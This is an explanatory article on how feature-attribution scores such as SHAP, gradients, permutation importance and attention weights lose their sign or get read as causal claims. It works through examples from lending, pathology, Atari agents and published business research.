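# How Attribution Scores Come to Be Read as Directions and Causes

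## What an attribution score measures and what a causal claim adds

Machine-learning models make predictions through calculations too long for a person to follow, so researchers have built many methods that condense those calculations into a few numbers. An attribution score is one such number. It assigns part of a model's output, or of its accuracy, to one input, one internal component or one connection between components. Readers usually see a score with a sentence that someone wrote about it. For example, when a lender refuses a loan because of a model's prediction, the sentence might be "income was the main driver of the refusal".

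That sentence can carry four claims. The first is about size, that income counted for more than the other factors. The second is about direction, meaning whether increasing a factor raises or lowers the outcome. Here the applicant presumably earned too little, but the sentence leaves the reader to infer that. The third is about the model, that a higher income figure would have produced a better score. The fourth is about the world, that a person who comes to earn more becomes less likely to default. An attribution score may support the first claim but not the other three.

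American lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, but they need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A lender can cite "length of residence" without adding "too short". Among other methods, the lender may name the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Either average is a reference value (also called a baseline), the standard against which an analyst computes an attribution, and the choice of baseline can change which factor the lender names. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 5 for length of residence. If people who only just passed averaged 14 and 12, residence has the larger shortfall, 7 points against 4. If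 all applicants averaged 20 and 13, income has the larger shortfall, 10 points against 8.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on an automated credit assessment and held that people must be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision and how. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. This would tell them about the lender's model, but not whether a higher income would make anyone a safer borrower.

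### What the common scores record

The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the model's output with respect to one input (a "feature") at the current values. It is a marginal effect, meaning the change in an outcome when one variable increases by a small or unit amount. A feature can matter a great deal and still have a tiny gradient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a one-input model, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034 because the curve has flattened by then. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one, returns the full 0.993. Both numbers are correct, since the gradient measures the effect of increasing x slightly from its current value and integrated gradients measures the whole change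 from the reference point.

A SHAP value is a signed share of the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. The sharing rule comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Bring the features in one at a time, record how far the expected prediction moves as each arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival:

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of features, the sum runs over all orders of the features, S is the set of features that come before feature i in a given order, and v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only S is available. The model cannot run with features missing, so the software fills them in, usually with values from other records.

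Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, define permutation importance as the rise in a model's prediction error after the analyst shuffles one feature's values across records. The score doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers the model's output. It can be negative, but that only means the error fell after shuffling.

Other scores come from inside a neural network. For every input, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention weights set the proportions in which the model mixes information from different words. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from the activations, such as whether a statement is true, and its accuracy is the score. A sparse autoencoder is a second network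 that learns to express each set of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a sparse autoencoder feature, and researchers commonly label it in words.

The remaining methods edit the network while it runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run, and steering adds a direction to the activations. In each case the researcher then observes the output. Researchers often use these edits to try to establish a circuit, a set of components said to carry out a particular behaviour.

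| Score | Does it have a sign? | Does the method change anything? | What does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes, unless the analyst keeps only the size | No | Nothing; calculus gives the response to a tiny change in the input |
| SHAP value | Yes, relative to the average prediction | Yes, in the usual version | Inputs: values from other records stand in for missing features |
| Permutation importance | No direction | Yes | Inputs: one feature's values move between records |
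| Attention weight | No | No | Nothing |
| Probe accuracy | No | No | Nothing in the model; the researcher trains a separate classifier |
| Sparse autoencoder feature activation | Usually no; zero or above | No | Nothing in the model; a second network re-describes its activations |
| Ablation effect | Yes | Yes | A component's contribution |
| Patching effect | Yes | Yes | An internal activation |
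| Steering effect | Yes | Yes | Activations, along one direction |

### Three levels of causal question

Whether a method changes anything matters because causal questions come in levels. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) distinguishes three. Association concerns what goes together in observed data, such as whether people who took aspirin have fewer headaches an hour later than people who did not. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x occurred. Intervention concerns what happens when someone changes something, such as whether people's headaches will go away if they take aspirin. This is written as P(y | do(x)). A counterfactual concerns one particular case, such as whether someone whose headache went away after taking aspirin would have recovered without it.

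Evidence for one level does not by itself answer a question at the next. People with bad headaches are more likely to take aspirin, so in raw data aspirin-takers may look worse off than everybody else, even if the drug works. Collecting more of the same data only makes the misleading comparison more precise. If severity (z) is the only common cause of taking aspirin (x) and the outcome (y), an analyst can correct the comparison by computing Σ P(y | x, z) P(z). This weights each severity by its frequency in the whole population, whereas the raw association weights it by its frequency among people who took the drug. The correction depends on the assumption that there are no other common causes, which Pearl notes the data can neither confirm nor refute in a three-variable case like this one. It is an identification assumption, a condition under which the available evidence is enough to settle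 a causal claim.

A randomised trial removes the problem of severity, but it can't show what the drug did for a particular patient. If half the patients given aspirin recover and half of those not given it also recover, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure some people and prolong the headaches of an equal number. The trial results would be the same either way, and nobody can observe how a patient who took the pill would have fared without it. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) formally restates the general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, by which two causal models that agree at a lower level need not, in general, agree at a higher one.

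*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the levels of the same ladder to audit interpretability papers, and also illustrates them with a language model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. Refusal can then be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute it, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both these activations and the refusal. If researchers replace the activations and the refusal rate changes, they have shown that intervening at this point alters refusal on the prompts they tried. They have not shown that this is the only mechanism for refusal, since other routes through the network may do the same job, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards). The counterfactual question is what change in the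 activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that worked.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for the narrowest counterfactual claims. A headache can't be repeated under identical conditions, but a researcher can run a model again on the same prompt, fix any randomness and change a single activation. The rerun can't show whether that activation represents the concept named in the claim, or which other parts of the computation should be held fixed.

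Even when a decision rule is completely known, the choice of what to hold fixed can determine which factor counts as a cause. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else. Alice, a woman with bad credit, applies and is refused. SHAP tends to split the responsibility roughly evenly between her gender and her credit score, although the bank never looked at the score. A plain "but for" test identifies neither factor as a cause, because changing either one alone leaves the decision the same. If Alice were a man, the bank would check the bad credit and refuse, and if she had good credit, the bank would still reject her without checking it. Gender counts as the cause only when the analyst varies it while holding fixed the fact that Alice did not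 fail a credit check. The phrase "main driver of the refusal" does not specify which of these tests is meant.

### Claims about the model and claims about the world

Attribution scores can measure how a model responds to a change, so it is too crude to dismiss them as correlational, as critics often do. Shuffling a column is an intervention, and so is swapping an activation. The gradient involves no experiment, but it gives the model's exact response to a very small change, because the analyst has the whole function. Sarpong and Commey also call the quantities behind most attribution methods associational, yet they describe the usual way of filling in missing features as a hard intervention.

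The analyst intervenes on the model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this precise by separating the true features of a person or object from the values fed into the algorithm. The two normally coincide, but an analyst can change the income fed into the algorithm without changing the person's actual income. The fed-in values cause the output because the program computes the output from them. The calculation requires no other causal knowledge, and it implies nothing about causes outside the computer.

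Their example also shows that some SHAP values do not describe the effect of interventions, even on the model. Take a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which does not use x₂, and data in which the two inputs are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. Suppose both are 1. If the analyst fills in the missing input by conditioning, using only records that match the known one, then knowing x₂ reveals x₁, and each feature gets a SHAP value of 1/4. If the analyst instead draws the missing input from all records, x₁ gets 1/2 and x₂ gets 0. Only the second calculation describes what changing each input does to the output.

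Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared interventional and conditional SHAP values on loans. They trained a linear model on LendingClub records to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This is good evidence about the model, but not about the borrowers, because the test changed only the data given to the model and not anyone's finances. For discovery, Chen and colleagues prefer the conditional version. In simulated drug responses that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, it recovered more of the 40 because it spreads credit across correlated genes. The result was a better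 list of candidate genes, which would still need laboratory testing.

SHAP divides up the difference between a prediction and a reference prediction. *CAS* (2026), which proposes a causal attribution score, contrasts this with a causal score, which must divide up the difference between the real outcomes under two courses of action. Either difference can be large while the other is small. For example, income may predict repayment because it accompanies a secure job, and the job security may be what prevents default. In that case, entering a higher income would improve the applicant's score, but a pay rise would not change the risk of default. An action with a real effect may also receive little predictive importance. *FADO* (2026) likewise distinguishes whether a feature helps predict an outcome from whether intervening on it would change that outcome.

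Moving from an attribution score to a causal claim requires the standard identification assumptions that *CAS* lists, none of which is a property of the model. Roughly, the treatment must be well defined, and the outcome observed under it must be the one that imposing it would produce. People who did and did not receive the treatment must be comparable once the analyst accounts for measured differences, and each kind of person must have had some chance of receiving it and some chance of not receiving it. The analyst must also state whether one person's treatment can affect another's outcome.

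Intervening on a model does not always reveal even an association in the world. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which a feature X₁ is independent of the outcome Y, and a second feature X₂ is a copy of X₁. The model predicts x₁ − x₂, which is always zero, and its expected squared error is 1. Shuffling X₁ means the two features no longer cancel, so the error rises to 3. X₁ therefore has a permutation importance of 2, although it carries no information about Y.

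*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combines the two distinctions, model versus world and causal versus correlational, in a table. One cell describes an analyst who correctly identifies what causes the model's output but wrongly implies that it also causes the outcome. The word "correlational" obscures this error. Some researchers want one score to cover both the model and the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) deliberately drops the separation between real features and model inputs and builds the causal relations among the real features into the attribution. The user must supply those relations, and any mistake in them carries over into the score.

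A causal reading of an attribution score can be examined by asking what the analyst measured, what someone then claimed, what added assumption connects the two, and what a test showed. An added assumption is a premise that the causal or directional reading needs but the method did not test. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues give an example that answers all four questions in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software's own documentation. They simulated 10,000 subscribers, trained a model to predict who would renew, and measured SHAP values, which rose with the number of bugs a customer had reported. The claim that bug reports increase renewals assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both. That assumption is false in the simulation, because customers with a greater need for the product, which is unmeasured, report more of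 the bugs they meet and also renew more often. When Dillon and colleagues set the number of reports to different values and reran the simulation, renewals did not change.

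## How importance scores without a sign are given a direction

An unsigned score gives only a size, so it is the same whether the thing scored raised or lowered the output. Analysts often start with signed numbers and remove the sign, sometimes for good reasons, and readers then assume a direction.

### Where the sign disappears

A saliency map is an image that marks how strongly each pixel affects a model's output. In the original version, as Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, describe it, the analyst computes a gradient for each colour channel of a pixel and keeps the sum or the maximum of the absolute values. With the maximum, the score of pixel i is

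Sᵢ = maxₖ |∂f/∂xᵢₖ|

where k runs over the colour channels. Other saliency maps lose the sign by squaring. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one patch of a video-game screen at a time and recorded the change in V, a game-playing model's estimate of its future reward:

S = ½ (V(original) − V(blurred))²

A blur that raises the estimate by 2 points and a blur that lowers it by 2 points both score 2.

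With tabular data, analysts commonly average the absolute SHAP values over many records. In the notation of *φ-Table* (2025), the importance of feature j is

Iⱼ = E|φⱼ(X)|

where φⱼ(X) is the feature's SHAP value for one record and E is the average. Permutation importance has no absolute value in its formula, but it measures error instead of output:

PIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X with feature j shuffled))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

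L is the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. Removing a useful feature from a model makes its predictions worse, whether the feature raised or lowered them.

Attention weights never have a sign in the first place. The model gives each input a raw score z and converts the scores into proportions:

αᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax makes every attention weight αᵢ positive, and the weights sum to one. *GCE-MIL* (2026) describes how pathology models use them. The model divides a tissue slide into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers hᵢ, and passes the weighted average Σ αᵢhᵢ to a classifier. If the classifier is linear with weights w, patch i contributes αᵢ(w·hᵢ) to its output. Because αᵢ is positive, the sign of w·hᵢ determines whether the patch raises or lowers the output, and a map of the attention weights doesn't show that sign.

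A researcher who ranks connections inside a network by the absolute value of their scores also loses the sign. A connection that scores −0.9 then ranks above one that scores +0.8, although the first inhibits its target and the second excites its target.

### Three features with the same importance

In the model f = 2a − 2b + 1.65(c² − 1), the features a, b and c are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The features don't interact, so each one's SHAP value is its own term in the formula. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is about 0.798, and that of c² − 1 is about 0.968. The mean absolute SHAP values are therefore 2 × 0.798 for both a and b and 1.65 × 0.968 for c, all about 1.60.

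A bar chart of these values would have three equal bars, even though increasing a always raises f and increasing b always lowers it. Increasing c from −2 to −1 lowers f by 4.95, while increasing it from 1 to 2 raises f by 4.95.

| Summary over all records | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| Permutation importance (squared error, perfectly fitted model) | 8.0 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
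| Mean SHAP value, sign kept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean gradient, sign kept | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |

None of the unsigned scores distinguishes a from b. Two of them rank c first, so a reader would be most likely to describe the feature that has no overall direction. The mean signed gradient distinguishes a from b, but it gives c a zero, the same score that a feature the model ignores would get. *φ-Table* includes a general proof that a feature can have positive importance but a coefficient of zero in the best linear summary of the model.

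### What readers add

People who give an unsigned score a direction make one or more of four assumptions. They may assume that an important input must promote the prediction, that its effect has the same direction over the input's whole range, that the effect doesn't depend on other inputs, or that existing knowledge of the subject already establishes the direction.

An input that counts against the prediction breaks the first assumption, and such inputs are common. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the input with the largest attention weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its original answer. Confidence rose instead, meaning the input had counted against the answer, in 31% of cases with Yelp reviews, 28% with news articles that the model sorted by topic, and 40% with questions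 about images. One Yelp review mentioned both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classed it as negative, and the attention weights marked both phrases as reasons for that label.

Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which has a sign, cut the three rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the sign, but in their own breakdown, multiplying by only the gradient's size gave lower rates (15%, 7% and 25%) than multiplying by only its sign (16%, 18% and 27%). The size is never negative, so it can't indicate direction. It must have helped by moving a different input to the top, one that more often supported the answer. Removing words or image regions also weakens the test by producing inputs unlike those the model learned from, although Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing them.

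Standard tests of explanations can miss this problem. On two of the models that answered questions about images, the input with the highest weight counted against the answer about 40% of the time. Raw attention still did well on two common measures of whether an explanation finds the inputs that matter.

In pathology, the colours of a heatmap can suggest a direction that attention weights don't have. A review, *Advances in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Analysis* (2024), describes the red regions of an attention heatmap as having a mutated BRAF gene and the blue regions as having the normal gene. But a low attention weight means only that a patch contributed little to the slide's result, so it isn't evidence that the tissue there has the normal gene.

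*DTFD-MIL* (2022) compared a standard attention model's heatmaps with known diagnoses on parts of five slides from a public cancer dataset. On slides without a tumour, the heatmaps always had strongly highlighted regions that a viewer would take for a tumour. The paper also computed a tumour probability for each patch, and by that measure most of those regions were negative. Five slides is a small sample, but there is reason to expect the same elsewhere. The attention weights must sum to one, so even a healthy slide has patches with more attention than the rest.

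The second assumption, that an effect runs one way, is false for any feature like c. Readers are especially likely to make it with tables of ingredients or doses, where they can mistake a high rank for advice to use more. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) is about the fatty particles that carry drugs to organs other than the liver. The researchers trained a logistic regression and two tree-based models, averaged the absolute SHAP values in each, and combined the three rankings into one. A logistic regression without added curved or interaction terms gives each feature a single direction, whereas a tree-based model can learn an effect that rises and then falls. So a feature could rank near the top in all three models even if its direction differed between them, and the combined ranking would be the same. The researchers also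 merged each feature's score with that of an indicator for missing values, so part of a score may reflect whether anyone had recorded the value.

The third assumption fails when features interact. Ewald and colleagues use a model with two independent yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂, that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Shuffling either feature makes the predictions much less accurate, so both are important. But changing X₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output if X₂ is 0 and lowers it if X₂ is 1, so the effect of X₁ has no single direction.

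The fourth assumption is harder to notice because the person making it usually knows the subject well. In the Atari game Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and can score quickly by digging a tunnel through the wall and getting the ball behind it. Earlier researchers had noted that strong game-playing models do this. Greydanus and colleagues found that, late in training, the saliency for their model's reward estimate was concentrated in the upper left corner, and they wrote that the agent "appears to learn about the value of tunneling". That interpretation requires a tunnel to raise the estimate. Their score was half a squared difference, so it would also have been high in that corner if the tunnel had lowered the estimate.

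Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the popular idea that such models learn to aim at tunnels, using a version of Breakout in which they could move the bricks. If the model had learned to recognise tunnels, the saliency should have followed the tunnel wherever they put it. Instead, it weakened when they shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location. This is good evidence against a general "tunnel detector" in the model they trained, which was not the one Greydanus and colleagues had studied. The test also tracked where the saliency appeared, not its sign, so it does not show whether a tunnel raised either model's estimate. The signed difference, which Greydanus and colleagues had to compute before squaring it, would have shown this directly.

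Atrey and colleagues found that in a second game, Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. They altered this score in four ways while the model played. The model's performance fell by different amounts, but the saliency followed nearly the same pattern each time. So even the size of the saliency was a poor guide to how a change would affect the model's play.

### Why analysts drop the sign

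If an analyst averages the signed SHAP values in the table above, all three features score zero, as if the model used none of them. The main argument for taking absolute values first is that it prevents positive and negative values from cancelling.

Taking the mean absolute SHAP value doesn't prevent all cancellation, because the terms that are added to get a single SHAP value can also have opposite signs. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) gives an example with a two-feature function defined on a ring of data points. The function depends on the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point, so its mean absolute value is zero too.

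Unsigned scores can also be very good for the narrower task of finding which features matter. Koenen and Wright simulated data in which 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, trained neural networks on it, and picked the 10 features with the largest absolute gradients. When the effects were linear, this method identified the right features almost perfectly. In their other simulations, the correlations between continuous features' signed gradients and their true contributions to individual predictions were scattered around zero.

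In photographs, the sign of a pixel's gradient may mean little. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a model that recognises balls. Brightening a dark ball on a bright background makes it look less like a ball, so the gradient is negative. A white ball on a dark background has a positive gradient, even though the ball is evidence for "ball" in both pictures. They found that absolute gradients gave clearer maps for varied photographs, but they recommend looking at the dataset before discarding the sign. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive gradient does indicate evidence for the digit.

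The sign of a pixel's slope can flip several times along the path that integrated gradients follows. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a version, ERIG, that ignores those flips. At each step it takes the change in the model's output, δf, and divides it among the pixels with weights that depend on the squared gradient g:

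wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

The setting τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the pixels with the steepest slopes. A pixel's final score is the sum of wᵢδf over all steps. It can still be negative, because the output can fall during a step.

Myana and colleagues then multiplied each weight by the sign of its gradient and compared the two versions on six image models. Restoring the sign made the scores worse at identifying pixels that affect the output. One test reveals pixels from the highest score down and tracks the model's confidence, and its result for one model fell from 0.69 to 0.41. The maps also became less stable under small changes to the image, but their overlap with the outline of the object improved on all six models, from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25. Myana and colleagues explain that gradients tend to keep the same sign on the object and alternate in the background,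 so the background cancels out. Cancelled pixels can still affect the output, which would account for the worse result on the first test.

They call the sign of the final score "clearly meaningful", and it is, but it is easy to misread. In the three-feature model, suppose the reference is zero for every feature and the input is a = 2, b = 1, c = 0. The output rises by 2. Ordinary integrated gradients assigns 4 to a, −2 to b and 0 to c. ERIG, with τ = 3, the value Myana and colleagues found effective, assigns about 0.88 to both a and b, and 0.23 to c. So b gets a positive score although it lowered the output, and c gets one although it never changed. This happens because all features share the sign of δf at each step. A positive score therefore means that the output mostly rose while the model was sensitive to that feature, and the feature itself may have lowered the output.

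### Displays that restore direction

Plotting the signed scores instead of averaging their sizes isn't enough by itself to show a feature's direction. In the three-feature model, the SHAP values of c are distributed differently from those of a and b, but a and b have exactly the same distribution, a bell curve centred on zero, because 2a and −2b are equally likely to take any given value.

The reference value can also shift all of a feature's contributions up or down. Koenen and Wright simulate an outcome to which X₂ adds its own value, where X₂ averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1. About 98% of X₂'s contributions are positive when measured from a reference of zero, but half are negative when measured from its average. Raising X₂ by one unit raises the outcome by one unit in either case.

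To recover the direction, the display has to relate each score to the feature's value. A dependence plot does this by plotting the feature's SHAP value against the feature's value. For the three-feature model, it shows a rising line for a, a falling line for b and a U-shape for c. An analyst with hundreds of features may want numbers instead. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that score chatbot answers, reports the mean absolute SHAP value alongside separate measures of direction and slope. A linear slope would be zero for c, so a zero slope with a large mean absolute value is a reason to check the curve.

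Pathology models can give scores a direction in similar ways. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) uses a design that scores each patch's own contribution to the diagnosis from 0 to 1. Patches above 0.5 count towards the diagnosis and those below count against it. *CAR-MIL* (2026) keeps the attention weights but produces two maps, one of regions that support the prediction and one of regions that would challenge it if they received more or less weight.

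A partial dependence curve can also give a false impression of a feature's effect. It plots the average prediction as the analyst sets one feature to each value in turn. For the model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, the curve is flat at 0.5, which wrongly suggests that the feature has no effect. A plot of individual SHAP values is more informative, because at X₁ = 1 half the points lie at +0.25 and half at −0.25, which shows that the direction of the feature's effect depends on something else. Partial dependence also combines values that may never occur together. In the earlier example of x₁ − x₂, with x₂ a copy of x₁, the curve rises steadily with x₁ although the prediction for every real record is zero.

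## Why a positive SHAP value does not mean a positive effect

Unlike the unsigned scores in the previous section, a SHAP value has a sign, which shows whether a feature's value pushed the prediction above or below the average. Readers often misread the sign as meaning that increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. The two meanings differ even in the simplest kind of model.

### The sign in a linear model

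A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

The coefficient βⱼ is the feature's marginal effect on the output. When feature j is available, its term in the expected prediction is βⱼxⱼ. When values from other records stand in for it, the term averages βⱼμⱼ, where μⱼ is the feature's mean. All the other terms cancel, so the difference is the same in every order of arrival:

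φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

If the coefficient is +3 and a person's value is one unit below the mean, the SHAP value is −3. Increasing the feature would still raise the output by 3 per unit. The SHAP value is negative only because this person is below the mean.

The score therefore has the same sign as the coefficient only when the feature's value is above the mean. If the feature's distribution is symmetric, this is true for half of all records, however good the model is. For other features, the share can be very different. If 10% of loan applicants have a cosigner and the coefficient for having one is positive, the score is positive for those 10% and slightly negative for everyone else. An applicant who is exactly average on every feature gets a score of zero for each, even if all the coefficients are large.

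The formula holds for the usual, interventional version of SHAP. In the conditional version, it holds only if the features are independent. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that, for linear models, correlation makes a feature's conditional score depend on the values of other features too.

### What business researchers concluded from the scores

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined how business researchers use SHAP and LIME. LIME, another popular method, fits a small linear model to a complex model's outputs around one record and uses the coefficients as scores. From more than 700 papers that matched their search, Ragodos and colleagues collected 150 that used either method to explain a model. Of these, 91% used SHAP and 14% used LIME.

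Ragodos and colleagues judged that 63 of the 150 papers they reviewed (42%) drew conclusions about how a variable relates to the real outcome. Another 15% used language that readers could take that way. About three quarters of the 63 came from what they count as top journals. They went through the search results until they had 150 suitable papers and did not draw a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

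Some of the 63 papers made claims about direction, while others only ranked features or selected the most important ones, so the 42% is not the share that misread a sign. One paper described positive SHAP values as a "facilitative effect" and negative ones as a "suppressive effect". Another recommended options whose mean SHAP value was positive. In a linear model, that mean is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's average in the explained records and its average in the reference records. It is zero if the two averages are equal. Otherwise, its sign depends on which records the analyst chose to explain.

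### Tests against known effects

To compare SHAP values with true effects, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features each. They used a linear rule with added noise to approve or reject each applicant, and trained a neural network that predicted these decisions with 86% accuracy. They then computed SHAP values for an approved applicant they called John.

John's largest positive score was for delinquencies (late payments in the last two years). In the simulation, each delinquency lowers an applicant's chance of approval. John had none, while the average applicant had about 12, so the formula gives him a positive score. A reader who took a positive score to mean a positive effect would wrongly conclude that late payments help people get loans.

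John also got a negative score for being married, although marriage has a small positive effect in the simulation. Ragodos and colleagues rightly present this as an example of a misleading sign, but it doesn't follow from the formula. Half the applicants were married, so John's value for marriage was above the mean, and a linear model with the right coefficient would have given him a positive score. The network had probably learned the wrong direction for marriage, although an error in estimating the SHAP value is also possible.

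Ragodos and colleagues measured sign agreement, which they call directionality. It is the share of records in which a feature's score has the same sign as its true marginal effect. If the true effect is almost zero, they count the score as correct when it is less than 1% of the largest score in that record. On 100 of the simulated applicants, SHAP did no better than scores drawn at random. But a symmetric feature would give about the same result even with a perfect linear model and exact SHAP values.

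They repeated the test on 100 simulated datasets with between 3 and 100 features. The conditions were close to ideal because the features were independent, the outcome followed a linear rule without noise, and the models were 82% to 99% accurate. SHAP's sign agreement generally fell below one half when there were more than 20 features.

Ragodos and colleagues call this worse than random guessing, but at least part of the shortfall comes from the scoring rule. The true coefficients were random whole numbers from −10 to 10. If all were equally likely, about one feature in 21 had no effect, and its score counted as correct only if it was close to zero. If none of those scores were close enough and SHAP was right half the time on the rest, the expected agreement would be 20/21 × 0.5, or about 0.48, and random scores would fall short of 0.5 by nearly as much.

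The results for LIME are more worrying because its scores are supposed to be slopes. Its sign agreement was also generally close to one half on the datasets with more than 20 features. Ragodos and colleagues prove that LIME can recover the coefficients of a linear function if it draws enough samples and does not sort the features into bins. In the loan data, drawing more samples from a wider neighbourhood improved LIME's signs for age, sex and having a cosigner.

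### Dividing by the distance from the mean

The formula suggests a correction, which Ragodos and colleagues also tested. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean gives

φⱼ / (xⱼ − μⱼ)

which in a linear model is exactly βⱼ. In the loan data, the correction greatly improved sign agreement for credit score and the features related to it. The average rank correlation between the scores and the true effects rose from about 0 to about 0.6.

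The correction made sign agreement worse for marriage and for having a cosigner. In the simulation, married applicants were more likely to have a cosigner, and under those conditions the corrected scores almost never had the right sign for marriage. This fits the explanation of John's score. If a network has learned that marriage counts against an applicant, its raw SHAP values will still happen to have the right sign for unmarried people. The correction removes these accidental matches and shows the network's mistake in every record.

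A SHAP value can mislead about direction because the reader ignores the mean or because the model learned something false. The correction deals only with the first problem. Better models reduced the second problem but did not eliminate it. Ragodos and colleagues trained one network that ranked approved applicants above rejected ones almost perfectly, but its corrected scores still had wrong signs. A much smaller network with nearly the same performance gave better signs for age and credit history. Averaging the scores of ten networks did not significantly improve SHAP's signs.

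The correction can also make scores worse when an effect isn't linear. In the three-feature model from the previous section, c has a mean of zero and contributes 1.65(c² − 1). At c = 0.5 its SHAP value is about −1.24, so the corrected score is about −2.5, but the slope there is +1.65. The corrected score has the wrong sign whenever c is between −1 and 1, which is 68% of records, while the raw score has the wrong sign in half. Very close to the mean, the correction divides by a number near zero, so the result can be enormous.

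Ragodos and colleagues also tried the correction with a simpler network on real home-loan applications from Boston. Nobody knows the true effects in those data, so they compared the scores with the coefficients from an earlier econometric study of the same applications. Sign agreement improved for 10 of the 12 features, but this shows better agreement with another model, not necessarily with the true effects.

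### Is it fair to compare a contribution with a slope?

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) lists the three properties that SHAP's developers promised. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the expected prediction. A feature marked as missing gets a score of zero. A feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features. None of these properties describes how the prediction changes when a feature's value increases.

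Koenen and Wright argue that, in general, gradients are not a suitable ground truth for methods that aim to split up an output. John's positive score for delinquencies is a good answer to what set him apart from the average applicant. An explanation of his approval would be odd if it counted his clean payment record against him.

The comparison is therefore an unfair test of SHAP as an explanation of models. But Ragodos and colleagues were testing a use they had found in published papers, and a slope is the right standard for that use. They say they did not assess SHAP's intended use, and they suggest using the scores to propose hypotheses that researchers then test by other means.

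People affected by a decision are likely to read SHAP values the same way the business researchers did. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who treats each feature's contribution as a guide to what would happen to a patient if someone changed that feature. The doctor is making a claim about what the model would predict for a different patient, but the SHAP value describes only this one.

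### Reading the score together with the feature's value

The best defence of SHAP is that its scores do show direction if the reader also sees the feature's values. Suppose each delinquency lowers a linear model's output by 0.75, and applicants have 12 delinquencies on average. An applicant with none gets a score of +9, and one with four gets +6. Both scores are positive, but the difference between them shows that four more delinquencies lower the output by 3.

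This works for any additive model, meaning one that computes a separate function gⱼ of each feature and adds the results. Günther and colleagues give the known formula for that case:

φⱼ(x) = gⱼ(xⱼ) − E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)]

The second term is the same for every record, so it cancels when the reader compares two records. A dependence plot therefore traces the true curve gⱼ, shifted up or down by a constant. The curve can bend, and the reader needs enough records to see where.

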